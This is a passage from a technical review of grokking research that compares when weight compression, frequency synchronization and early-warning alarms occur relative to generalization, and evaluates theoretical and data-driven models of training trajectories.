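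### Claims of other timings

Yunis and colleagues (2024) report that validation loss drops at the same time as all the weight matrices become low-rank. Truong disputes this because the embeddings in his MLPs took at least 10,000 steps after onset to finish compressing. Both claims may be right for different networks, since 87% of the compression in one of his own transformers came before onset. Mehendale and Chopra found a fairly similar figure in their transformers, which also lack LayerNorm, with about 78% of the fall in the embeddings' effective rank coming before onset.

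That 78% includes the early decay of the random initial weights. In the MLP input matrix, about a third of the fall came after onset when counted from step 0, but 63% did when counted from the plateau that follows the early decay. One reader could therefore say the curve fell mostly before onset, and another that it fell mostly after. A third could say the two happened at the same time, since 900 steps take up less than 4% of the width of a plot that covers 25,000.

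Lei and Xu (2026) describe grokking as construction followed by compression. They track it through the network's Jacobian, which measures how each output responds to small changes in each input. The transformers Mehendale and Chopra studied fit this order. Nanda and colleagues' restricted loss, which falls as the generalizing circuit forms, had fallen halfway about 2,000 steps before onset, well before rank fell most steeply.

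*Circuit Synchronization Precedes Generalization* (Sivasankar, 2026) dated an even earlier part of the construction. For each neuron in the first MLP layer of a two-layer transformer, Sivasankar averaged the activation over all pairs with the same sum and found the strongest frequency in those averages. The measure is the share of neurons whose strongest frequency is the most common one, rescaled so that chance gives 0. In nine runs on addition, it passed 0.80 between 500 and 3,000 steps before onset, with an average lead of 1,722 steps. Checkpoints were 500 steps apart, so in the two runs with a recorded lead of 500 steps, the true lead could be anything from 1 to 999 steps.

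In a single run on multiplication, the measure passed 0.80 about 10,000 steps after onset. Sivasankar's retitled revision of the paper, *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, suggests that this lag came from the order of the numbers. Like division, multiplication has a simple Fourier structure only when the numbers are in exponent order. With that order, a threshold of 0.50 and a checkpoint every 100 steps, the measure passed the threshold before grokking in all 20 runs at p = 97, compared with only three of the 20 when the same activations were analyzed in the usual order.

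The lower threshold favoured the exponent order somewhat. Untrained networks already scored up to about 0.24 in that order but only 0.05 in the usual one, so the usual order's score had to rise further to reach the threshold. When Sivasankar instead required equal rises above these starting levels, the exponent order still came first in at least 16 of 20 runs at every prime.

The table compares what these studies dated and how:

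| Study | Matrix or layer | Measure | Dating rule | Interval | Lag from onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sivasankar, first version, addition | First MLP layer | Share of neurons with one frequency | Passes 0.80 | 500 | −500 to −3,000 |
| Sivasankar, revised version, multiplication mod 97 | First MLP layer | The same share, in exponent order | Stays above 0.50 for 500 steps | 100 | −1,237 |
| Mehendale and Chopra, transformer | MLP input matrix | Directions that the outputs need | Halfway down | 250 | −862 |
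| Mehendale and Chopra, transformer | MLP input matrix | Effective rank | Steepest fall | 250 | +905 |
| Mehendale and Chopra, MLP | First weight matrix | Effective rank | Below 99% of maximum | 500 | +6,367 |

Most of the disagreement comes from definitions. The frequencies settle early and the unused weights disappear late, so one can lead generalization while the other lags it. Truong measured his lag of at least 10,000 steps to the end of the compression, whereas Mehendale and Chopra measured the transformer's 900-step lag to the point where the compression was steepest. But some differences between architectures are real. Truong used the same definition for all his networks and still found that adding LayerNorm to a transformer moved most of the compression from before onset to after it.

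### Warnings before generalization

A change that reliably comes before grokking might also warn that grokking is on its way. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* proposes such a signal, the commutator defect. To compute it, the program takes a gradient step on one batch of training data and then a step on another. It returns to the starting weights, takes the same steps in the opposite order, and compares the results:

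$$D=\frac{\lVert\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}\rVert}{\lVert\eta g_A\rVert\,\lVert\eta g_B\rVert}$$

If the loss had no curvature, the gradients would be the same everywhere and the order of the steps wouldn't matter. A large D means that the first step changed the gradient for the second. The program measures D every 100–500 steps and raises an alarm when D exceeds both 20 and ten times its baseline, which is the median of the first three measurements.

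The paper tests this on the bracket language and on SCAN, a task that translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions. It defines grokking as at least 98% test accuracy at three evaluations in a row. Of the 12 SCAN runs that grokked, 11 had an alarm 800 to 112,000 steps beforehand, and one had none. In the bracket runs, the leads ranged from 200 to 65,000 steps.

These leads depend heavily on the accuracy rule. For three seeds on each task, the paper also dates grokking by the first step with 95% accuracy, which cuts the average lead from about 4,700 steps to 800 on brackets and from about 5,800 to 2,000 on SCAN. In one bracket run with a high learning rate, accuracy first passed 98% at step 900, when the alarm went off, but didn't stay there for three evaluations until step 11,900. The lead in that run is either zero or 11,000 steps, depending on whether accuracy has to stay above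 98%.

The paper also fits a power law in which the lead grows slightly faster than the grokking step, with an exponent of 1.18 and an R² of 0.990 on SCAN. This law can't forecast anything during a run because it takes the grokking step as its input. An uninformative alarm would also give nearly the same fit: replacing all 11 alarm steps with step 1,000 gives an exponent of 1.21 and an R² of 0.985. In three bracket runs at the same learning rate, the real alarm went off at step 200 each time, and grokking followed at steps 2,900, 4,400 and 7,500.

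The controls don't show whether the alarm is specific to grokking. A false positive is an alarm in a run that doesn't grok. The paper reports zero false positives because its six runs without weight decay never grokked, but it doesn't count how many of them triggered the alarm. It mentions that D grew 30- to 50-fold in similar controls on modular arithmetic, which would satisfy one of the alarm rule's two conditions, a tenfold increase.

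Mehendale and Chopra tested a measure of how strongly the weights concentrate on single frequencies, including in networks that never grokked. They set an alarm at three standard deviations above the measure's average over a baseline window at the start of training. In the transformer, with baseline windows of 2,500 or 5,000 steps, the alarm went off before onset in all 14 of the original seeds that grokked, but also in all seven runs that never did.

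In the MLP, the alarm usually went off as soon as the baseline window ended, so the choice of window determined the lead. Windows of 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 steps gave typical leads of 10,000, 7,500 and 2,500 steps. Mehendale and Chopra tried 63 combinations of measure, window and threshold on the MLP. Only one, based on the size of the gradient, detected every onset early without false alarms, and they treat it as exploratory because they tried so many.

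Sivasankar notes that all 179 runs that grokked in the revised study had memorized their training data first, and that on average memorization preceded grokking by more than the frequency measure did. Any quantity that changes while the network fits its training data will therefore precede grokking. Within a task, the step at which the frequencies synchronized had a correlation of only 0.18 with the grokking step. The revised paper no longer presents a lead over grokking as proof that a circuit has formed.

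Some dates are also available only after the run. Nobody can identify the steepest slope until training ends, and a centred average of five points at 250-step intervals needs data from 500 steps later. A warning that works during training needs a rule that is fixed in advance and uses only past measurements. It also must not trigger in runs that won't grok, and it must give a rough estimate of the time left before grokking. The commutator alarm meets the first requirement, but the published results don't show that it meets the other two.

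### Order in time and cause

Even exact dates wouldn't show that one change caused the other, because a third factor can produce both. Weight decay is an obvious candidate. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks (2026)* reports that neither grokking nor low-rank weights appear without enough of it. Weight decay could produce both the jump in accuracy and the fall in rank by removing the memorized solution. But this can't explain every case, because Mehendale and Chopra's MLP grokked at about the same step with or without weight decay, and its rank fell further without it.

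In a small experiment in the first version of the paper, Sivasankar copied a network at step 1,000 and continued training the copies with weight decays of 1, 2 and 3. Onset came 3,000, 1,500 and 1,000 steps later. This suggests that weight decay controls the length of the delay, but it doesn't show that the synchronized frequencies play any part. The revised paper mentions the result only as a possible explanation that Sivasankar hasn't re-examined.

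A dating rule can also place a cause after its effect. The fall in the synthetic curve began 1,000 steps before onset, but the 90% rule dated it 3,750 steps after onset. Statistical tests of order don't solve this problem. A Granger test checks whether past values of one series help predict another. In the MLP, changes in accuracy predicted changes in rank in all 15 seeds, while the reverse held in at most six. Mehendale and Chopra point out that accuracy is flat for most of training, so the test results mostly reflect the fact that accuracy changed first.

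Testing for cause requires an intervention. If low rank causes generalization, forcing a matrix to have low rank from the start should make grokking happen earlier. Mehendale and Chopra tested this by writing a matrix as a product, W = AB, whose inner dimension r limits its rank. Factorizing a matrix also changes how the optimizer updates it, even when r is too large to limit the rank, so they compared each rank-limited network with a factorized one that had no effective limit.

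In the MLP, factorizing the first matrix sped up grokking, but capping the factorized matrix's rank at 32 slowed it down. The network grokked at about step 12,500 with an ordinary first matrix, step 1,700 with the factorized control, and step 4,100 with the cap. Without the control, the threefold speed-up from the ordinary matrix to the capped one would have looked like an effect of low rank.

They trained five transformers for each setting:

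| Capped matrix | Rank limit | Runs that grokked | Average onset of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, not factorized | None | 5 of 5 | 10,500 |
| MLP input | None (control) | 5 of 5 | 14,100 |
| MLP input | 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 |
| MLP input | 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| MLP input | 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 |
| MLP input | 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 |
| Embedding | None (control) | 5 of 5 | 18,050 |
| Embedding | 32 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 |
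| Embedding | 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| Embedding | 16 | 0 of 5 | – |
| Embedding | 8 | 0 of 5 | – |

Capping the embedding stopped 15 of 20 runs from grokking. The averages exclude runs that failed to grok, so the onset of 12,500 for the MLP input matrix comes from a single run and isn't evidence of a speed-up. Mehendale and Chopra conclude that compression is a signature of grokking and not its cause.

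The caps are good evidence that low rank from the start doesn't help, but the count of 15 failures should be read with caution. The finished embedding uses about eight directions, so a cap of 8 may leave too little room. Without those five runs, 10 of 15 still failed. The results are also erratic, with one success at a cap of 32 and four at a cap of 24. The main runs lasted 25,000 steps. If these did too, some of the failed runs may only have needed more time, since even the embedding control took 18,050 steps on average.

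*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* also reports interventions, but their effects are harder to interpret. On SCAN, adding noise to increase the commutator defect led to grokking at about step 8,500. The paper describes this as 32% faster than the fastest unmodified run, but that run took about 9,500 steps, so the gain is closer to 11%. Elsewhere in the paper, unmodified runs at the same learning rate took only 6,500–7,200 steps. Suppressing the part of the gradient outside the main directions of training delayed or prevented grokking, but it also removed much of the gradient available to the optimizer.

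A rank cap at step 0 also can't show what happens when a network loses directions later. Early in training, the network may need spare directions for the many frequencies it will eventually drop. Removing the right components later can help, as it did when Nanda and colleagues kept only the key frequencies of a network that hadn't yet generalized.

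## Fitting equations and hidden states to trajectories

An equation for a trajectory predicts values for steps between checkpoints and after the run has ended, while a plot of 400 checkpoints shows only those 400 values. Researchers can test these predictions against measurements from steps that weren't used to build the equation. Some researchers derive an equation from the task and the network, while others fit a general-purpose model to recorded data.

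### Embeddings as interacting points

Liu and colleagues derived an equation for ordinary addition, without a modulus. Their toy network adds the embeddings of the two inputs and passes the sum to a decoder, a small MLP that produces the answer. Suppose the training set contains 6 + 8 and 5 + 9. Both equal 14, so once the network has fitted its training data, the decoder gives the same output for both sums of embeddings. If the decoder never gives the same output for two different inputs, the sums themselves must be equal:

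$$E_5+E_9=E_6+E_8$$

The four points then form a parallelogram, which is how the network can add pairs it wasn't trained on. If 5 + 9 is missing from the training set but training on other pairs has moved the points into this parallelogram, the decoder receives the same vector for 5 + 9 as for 6 + 8 and outputs 14.

Liu and colleagues replace the training loss with an effective loss, which measures how far the embeddings are from satisfying these equations:

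$$\ell_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{Z_0\,|P|}\sum_{(i,j,m,n)\in P}\lvert E_i+E_j-E_m-E_n\rvert^2,\qquad Z_0=\sum_k\lvert E_k\rvert^2$$

P is the list of parallelograms that follow directly from the training pairs. Dividing by $Z_0$ prevents the embeddings from lowering the loss by shrinking to zero. After centring and scaling, each embedding moves in the direction that lowers this loss, like a particle that the others push and pull, and the decoder no longer appears in the description.

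The numerator is quadratic, so Liu and colleagues write the motion as a linear equation and solve it exactly:

$$\frac{dR}{dt}=-HR,\qquad R(t)=\sum_i a_i v_i e^{-\lambda_i t}$$

R lists the positions of the numbers, H contains the curvature of the effective loss, and each pattern $v_i$ shrinks at its own rate $\lambda_i$. Two of the rates are always zero, because shifting or stretching all the numbers together leaves every parallelogram intact. If the third-smallest rate, $\lambda_3$, is positive, all the other patterns shrink to zero and the numbers end up evenly spaced on a line. With learning rate η, the slowest of these patterns shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) every $1/(\lambda_3\eta)$ steps. If $\lambda_3$ is zero, the training data also allow other arrangements, and the theory doesn't predict full generalization.

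### The smallest case

The theory needs at least four numbers before it can predict an unseen answer. The numbers 0 to 3 form ten pairs, counting a + b and b + a as one. Suppose the network trains on all of them except 0 + 3. The training pairs then give two equations:

$$E_0+E_2=2E_1,\qquad E_1+E_3=2E_2$$

Adding them gives $E_0+E_3=E_1+E_2$. A network that satisfies both equations therefore treats 0 + 3 like 1 + 2 and answers 3.

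For one-dimensional embeddings with a variance of 1, $\lambda_3$ is 0.5, so a learning rate of 0.001 gives a predicted time of 2,000 steps. If the numbers 0 to 3 start at −0.75, −0.85, −0.05 and 1.65, the gap between $E_0+E_3$ and $E_1+E_2$ falls from 1.80 to 0.73 after 2,000 steps and 0.10 after 6,000, when the numbers are almost evenly spaced. These figures include a term, omitted from the linear equation, that keeps the overall size constant. The term rescales all the positions together, so it doesn't change how fast they approach even spacing.

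The prediction depends on which equations the training set supplies:

| Equations from the training pairs | $\lambda_3$ | Predicted steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 + 3 = 1 + 2 | 0 | Never |
| 0 + 2 = 1 + 1 and 1 + 3 = 2 + 2 | 0.50 | 2,000 |
| 0 + 2 = 1 + 1 and 0 + 3 = 1 + 2 | 0.69 | 1,450 |
| All three | 1.00 | 1,000 |

Liu and colleagues measure progress in real networks with the representation quality index (RQI), the share of all correct parallelograms that the embeddings satisfy within a small tolerance. In one comparison, they use a tolerance of 0.01. With that tolerance, the RQI in the four-number example stays at 0 until about step 9,200, then jumps to 2/3 and reaches 1 at about step 10,600. The numbers approach their final positions smoothly throughout, so the jump comes entirely from the tolerance.

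### Comparison with trained networks

For the numbers 0 to 9, the theory predicts that a random training set is likely to force the embeddings onto a line only if it contains more than about 40% of the 55 pairs. The time the toy networks took to reach an RQI of 0.95 showed a transition at the same fraction. Above the threshold, both the predicted and the measured times fell as the training set grew. The paths of the individual numbers also looked similar in theory and in training, and settled after about $3/(\lambda_3\eta)$ steps.

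Liu and colleagues describe the agreement on times and paths as qualitative, and suggest that the missing decoder explains the differences. The optimizer may matter too. They trained the toy embeddings with Adam in their hyperparameter sweeps, and if they also used it here, the conversion into steps is only rough. Under plain gradient descent, an embedding slows as its gradient shrinks, but Adam largely cancels the size of the gradient.

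Because the equation leaves out the decoder, it also gives only the time until structure forms, not the time until memorization. It therefore can't predict the delay between them, which depends on the decoder. Toy networks with a fast decoder and slow embeddings memorized without generalizing. With four numbers, real networks sometimes formed only some of the parallelograms that their training data implied, and a slower decoder gave better results.

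The more serious limitation is that the equation doesn't apply to modular addition. Modulo 5, the parallelograms require the step from 0 to 1 to equal the step from 1 to 2, and so on, back around to 0. Five equal steps that return to their starting point must have length zero, so the equations all hold only if the embeddings are identical, which rules out a circle. In the earlier five-number example, 1 + 1, 3 + 4 and 0 + 2 all equal 2, but their summed embeddings have lengths of 2, 1.62 and 0.62, and the one for 3 + 4 points in the opposite direction to the other two.

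If the training set is the complete table for a prime p, the symmetry of the equations also makes every pattern shrink at the same rate. After rescaling, the predicted embeddings never change, so the equations can't explain why some frequencies outcompete others. Liu and colleagues suggest measuring distance through the decoder, so that all the points it assigns to one answer count as close together. That could fix the theory, but it would require a model of the decoder.

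The RQI has a similar problem in wide networks. If the embeddings form a perfect line in one dimension and are random in the others, the RQI is close to 0, even though a decoder that ignores the random dimensions can generalize.

### Moving along the zero-loss set

Other theories model the weights. The full weight trajectory has too many dimensions to analyze, so *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) tracks only the overall size of the weights. This works only if the weights quickly reach the lowest training loss possible at their current size, and if networks with weights of the same overall size then generalize equally well.

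In *The Geometry of Grokking*, Musat (2025) models the direction of the weights as well as their size. He argues that after memorization, the network moves along the set of weights that give zero training loss, in the direction that shrinks the weights fastest.

His simplest example is a model with two weights, $\hat y=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, which learns addition from the single example 1 + 1 = 2. Any weights that add to 2 fit the example. Starting from (−1, 1), the weights quickly reach about (0, 2), which fits the example but gives wrong answers elsewhere. Weight decay then moves them slowly along the line of solutions to about (1, 1), which has the smallest weights and adds any two numbers almost correctly. In continuous time, with a penalty of λ times the squared weights, the difference between the two weights shrinks as $e^{-2\lambda t}$ during this slow stage. Making weight decay ten times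 weaker therefore makes the stage last ten times as long.

For larger networks, Musat proves that close to the zero-loss set, the gradient of the loss points almost straight at the set. The gradient can hold the network there, but only weight decay moves it much along the set. The proof assumes squared-error loss, a smooth network, continuous-time training, vanishingly small weight decay, and at least as many weights as there are output values in the training data.

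Musat then derives an equation for the embeddings of a two-layer network, assuming that the output layer always has the smallest weights that fit the training data exactly. The embeddings E then move downhill on

$$\mathcal R(E)=\lambda\lVert E\rVert^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(Y^\top(HH^\top)^{-1}Y\big)$$

where H now contains the hidden activations on the training pairs and Y the correct answers. The second term is λ times the squared size of the output weights, so the embeddings move towards arrangements that keep both layers small.

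He simulated this equation five times for addition modulo 37, with 512 hidden units and 70% of the pairs. Test accuracy stayed at chance for about 500 steps, began to rise after about 1,000 and was perfect after about 2,000. The embeddings also formed circles. This shows that shrinking the weights is enough to produce late generalization and circular embeddings in this model. But the simulation forces the training loss to be exactly zero throughout, so it has no memorization phase, and the delay is measured from the first step.

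The 1,000 steps also depend on the simulation's step size of 0.001, and the simulated equation leaves out a factor of 2λ. In a network trained with a learning rate of 1 and λ of 0.0001, the same distance would take about 5,000 steps.

Musat used those settings to test the main claim on five real networks that learned addition modulo 11. At every training step, he compared the network's direction of movement with the direction that reduces the weights fastest on the zero-loss set. The match was closest during grokking. However, he measured each movement over the previous ten steps to cancel fast oscillations. Because ten is even, an oscillation that changes sign at every step would cancel completely. The test therefore supports the equation as a description of average motion but gives little information about individual updates.

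Many grokking networks fall outside these assumptions. Cross-entropy never reaches exactly zero with finite weights, so it has no zero-loss set, and Musat leaves it to future work. The main network of Nanda and colleagues also has too few weights, about 226,000 for about 433,000 output values (3,830 training pairs with 113 scores each). Even the simulation barely meets the requirement of more hidden units than training pairs, with 512 units for about 492 pairs.

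### A delay without new features

The theories of Liu and colleagues and of Musat both connect generalization with a change in the embeddings. *On Grokking and the Dynamics of Generalization* (Amir, 2026) proves that a long delay and a sudden jump can occur without any change in features. In its construction, training reduces different parts of the error at very different rates. A part that shrinks slowly can add almost nothing to the training loss but have a large effect on the test answers.

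In a simplified version, the training loss is $e^{-2t}+0.0001\,e^{-0.002t}$, which drops below 0.0002 by time 5. The right answer on each test question leads the best wrong answer by $1-c\,e^{-0.001t}$, with c between 2 and 2.2 depending on the question. This lead becomes positive at time 1,000 ln c, so every test answer changes from wrong to right between times 693 and 788. The jump is short because the questions have similar values of c, not because anything in the model speeds up at that point.

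Amir also proves that, in general, nobody can tell from the training dynamics alone whether or when a network will generalize. The same training run can generalize on one set of test inputs and fail on another. To predict grokking, a model fitted only to training measurements therefore needs an assumption about how training errors relate to test errors.

### Hidden Markov models

Data-driven models don't start from an explanation of learning. In *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained networks with many random seeds, recorded statistics such as the norm, mean and variance of the weights, and fitted a hidden Markov model to the resulting sequences. The model's input is therefore a set of scalar curves computed from the weights, not a representation trajectory.

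A hidden Markov model assumes that the network is in one of K unobserved states at each recorded step. Each state has its own typical values for the statistics, with some random spread, and a table gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. The fitting algorithm starts with a guess, estimates how likely each state is at each step, and uses those estimates to update the typical values and the table. It repeats this until the fit stops improving. Researchers can then label every step with its most likely state and draw a diagram of the state sequences in training runs with different seeds.

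Hu and colleagues applied the method to grokking tasks, image classification and language modelling. They found "detour" states, which only some runs visit and which are associated with slower convergence. The method helps compare seeds by reducing dozens of curves to a few routes between states. This association doesn't show that detours cause the slowdown, since whatever slows a run could also change its weight statistics.

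The states may not correspond to real phases either, because the model divides even a smooth curve into states. Suppose a statistic falls in a straight line from 1 to 0. With K states, the best fit cuts the line into K bands, and adding states keeps improving the fit. The Bayesian information criterion, a common rule for limiting the number of states, would select 11 states for 1,000 readings of this line and 32 for 10,000. Recording the statistic more often would therefore make the process appear to have more phases, even though it has none.

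Noise in real measurements would lower these numbers, but the problem remains. Before treating a boundary between states as an event, researchers should check that it stays at the same step when they change K or remove some checkpoints. They should also check whether a smooth curve predicts new seeds just as well.

### Linear operators

A different approach fits a matrix that turns the network's state at one step into its state at the next. Redman, Bello-Rivas and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Equivalent Training Dynamics*, use dynamic mode decomposition (DMD). They record a vector at each step, such as some of the network's weights, and place the vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix Z. A second matrix Z′ contains the same vectors one step later. The best linear rule is

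$$U=Z'Z^{\dagger}$$

where † denotes the pseudoinverse, which gives the least-squares fit. Training isn't linear, but Koopman theory shows that a linear rule can describe a nonlinear system exactly if it follows enough functions of the state. In practice, Redman and colleagues add earlier readings to each vector and keep a limited number of patterns.

The eigenvalues of U describe how these patterns change. A pattern with an eigenvalue of 0.99 shrinks by 1% per step, and one with −0.99 also changes sign at every step. A pair of complex eigenvalues describes an oscillation, and an eigenvalue with a magnitude above 1 describes growth. Reordering the hidden units doesn't change the eigenvalues, so researchers can compare runs without first aligning their weights. Two systems that both settle towards a stable point have the same eigenvalues exactly when a continuous, reversible change of coordinates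 turns one into the other.

Redman and colleagues compared transformers that grokked modular addition with transformers whose overall weight size they held constant, which prevented grokking. They trained 20 of each and analyzed only the first 100 steps, when the test losses were still similar. The constrained networks had a complex pair of eigenvalues on the unit circle, while the grokking networks had a pair outside it, which indicates growing oscillations. Redman and colleagues suggest that such differences might make it possible to predict grokking.

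The comparison doesn't yet support that use, because the constraint itself could explain the difference. Weights that can't grow overall are unlikely to produce growing patterns, whether or not the network would later grok. A better control would be unconstrained networks that fail to grok, for example because they have too little training data. Growing patterns also don't fit the condition that both systems settle towards a stable point.

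A model fitted to 100 steps is also unreliable when extrapolated far beyond them. An eigenvalue of 1.02 implies sevenfold growth over 100 steps, which is plausible early in training, but growth by a factor of about 10⁸⁶ over 10,000 steps.

Aliasing also affects the fitted eigenvalues. Measuring every Δ steps turns an eigenvalue μ into $\mu^{\Delta}$. At an interval of two steps, both 0.99 and −0.99 become about 0.98, so a pattern that changes sign at every step looks the same as one that fades smoothly. More data at the same interval cannot separate them.

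### When the linear model fails

In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) use the failure of a linear model as the signal of a grokking transition. They trained a two-layer transformer on 40% of the pairs for addition modulo 97, for up to 6,000 steps. Every two steps, they recorded the log-probability of the right answer on each of 100 fixed training examples and summarized the values by 19 percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th.

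They then divided the run into windows of 500 steps, or 250 readings, and joined several consecutive readings into one longer vector. Within each window, they fitted a linear rule, kept its ten main patterns and used them to reconstruct the whole window from its first vector. The residual is the reconstruction error relative to the size of the data. A high residual means a few steadily growing, shrinking or oscillating patterns don't describe the window well.

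The paper gives the number of readings joined into each vector as 4 in one place and 32 in another, which could change what the residual measures. With 32, each vector has 608 entries, but a window contains only about 218 vectors. A linear rule can then usually fit every transition exactly, so the residual would mainly reflect the information lost by keeping only ten patterns.

The alarm goes off when the residual exceeds ten times the run's baseline in two consecutive windows. On new seeds, it went off in four of five runs that grokked and in six of 12 that didn't. In the four that grokked, it went off a median of 1,068 steps before test accuracy first passed 99% (95% confidence interval 142 to 2,426). On an earlier set of seeds, the same rule detected none of the runs that grokked. The alarm is therefore too unreliable to predict grokking in a single run, and Wang and colleagues describe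 it as a way to find periods worth inspecting, not as a universal predictor.

The residual's peak is even less specific. With a weight decay of 1, it came around step 4,400 on average, about 1,000 steps after the average onset. With a weight decay of 2, it came about 3,600 steps after onset. The highest peaks occurred without weight decay, in runs that didn't generalize within 6,000 steps. Slingshots may explain these peaks, because a few smooth patterns can't easily reproduce a sudden spike after a quiet stretch.

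Some evidence suggests that a high residual reflects a real property of the network. When Wang and colleagues added the same relative amount of noise to the weights, networks in high-residual windows deviated about three times as much as those in low-residual windows, though this result comes from only four and five runs. Halving the learning rate whenever the residual rose didn't reliably speed up grokking.

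The method also predicts less well than one might expect from a dynamical model. With a weight decay of 1, its error in predicting the next reading was 28%, compared with 38% for assuming no change. If readings only two steps apart typically differ by 38%, much of the motion may be too fast for the readings to capture.

All the successful results use output probabilities, not internal representations. Wang and colleagues also tried hidden activations, but this version raised no alarm in any of four runs that grokked. They attribute this to their set-up, which suits single numbers better than high-dimensional vectors. It is therefore still unclear whether a linear model of hidden activations could detect grokking.

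### Telling rival models apart

Several of these models reproduce a long delay followed by a jump, so matching an accuracy curve isn't strong evidence for any of them. They differ more in how the delay should change with the settings. In Musat's theory, doubling the weight decay halves the time spent moving along the zero-loss set. Two sets of runs come close to this. In Sivasankar's small experiment, the delay was inversely proportional to the weight decay. In the runs of Wang and colleagues, raising the weight decay from 1 to 2 moved the average onset from step 3,398 to step 1,528, a factor of 2.2.

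Neither result favors Musat's equation over other theories in which weight decay gradually removes a memorized solution, because they all predict roughly the same scaling. Mehendale and Chopra's MLP doesn't fit any of these theories, since it grokked at about the same step with and without weight decay.

Another useful test is whether the embeddings have to change. Salah and Yevick's network didn't grok when its embeddings were frozen, as Liu and colleagues' theory would predict. Yudin's network generalized while its embeddings barely moved, which that theory can't explain. But this result doesn't establish Amir's mechanism, because circles formed in later layers.

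The small number of runs also limits these comparisons. Four detections in five runs are compatible with a true detection rate from 28% to 99%, and six false alarms in 12 are compatible with a true false-alarm rate from 21% to 79%. Recording the same runs more densely wouldn't narrow either range.

Dense records are more useful for testing a model's predicted path within one run. Researchers could fit each model to the steps before grokking onset, fix its parameters, and compare its predictions with the representations at later steps. They should also test whether the model predicts these representations better than a simple baseline, such as assuming no further change or extending the recent trend.
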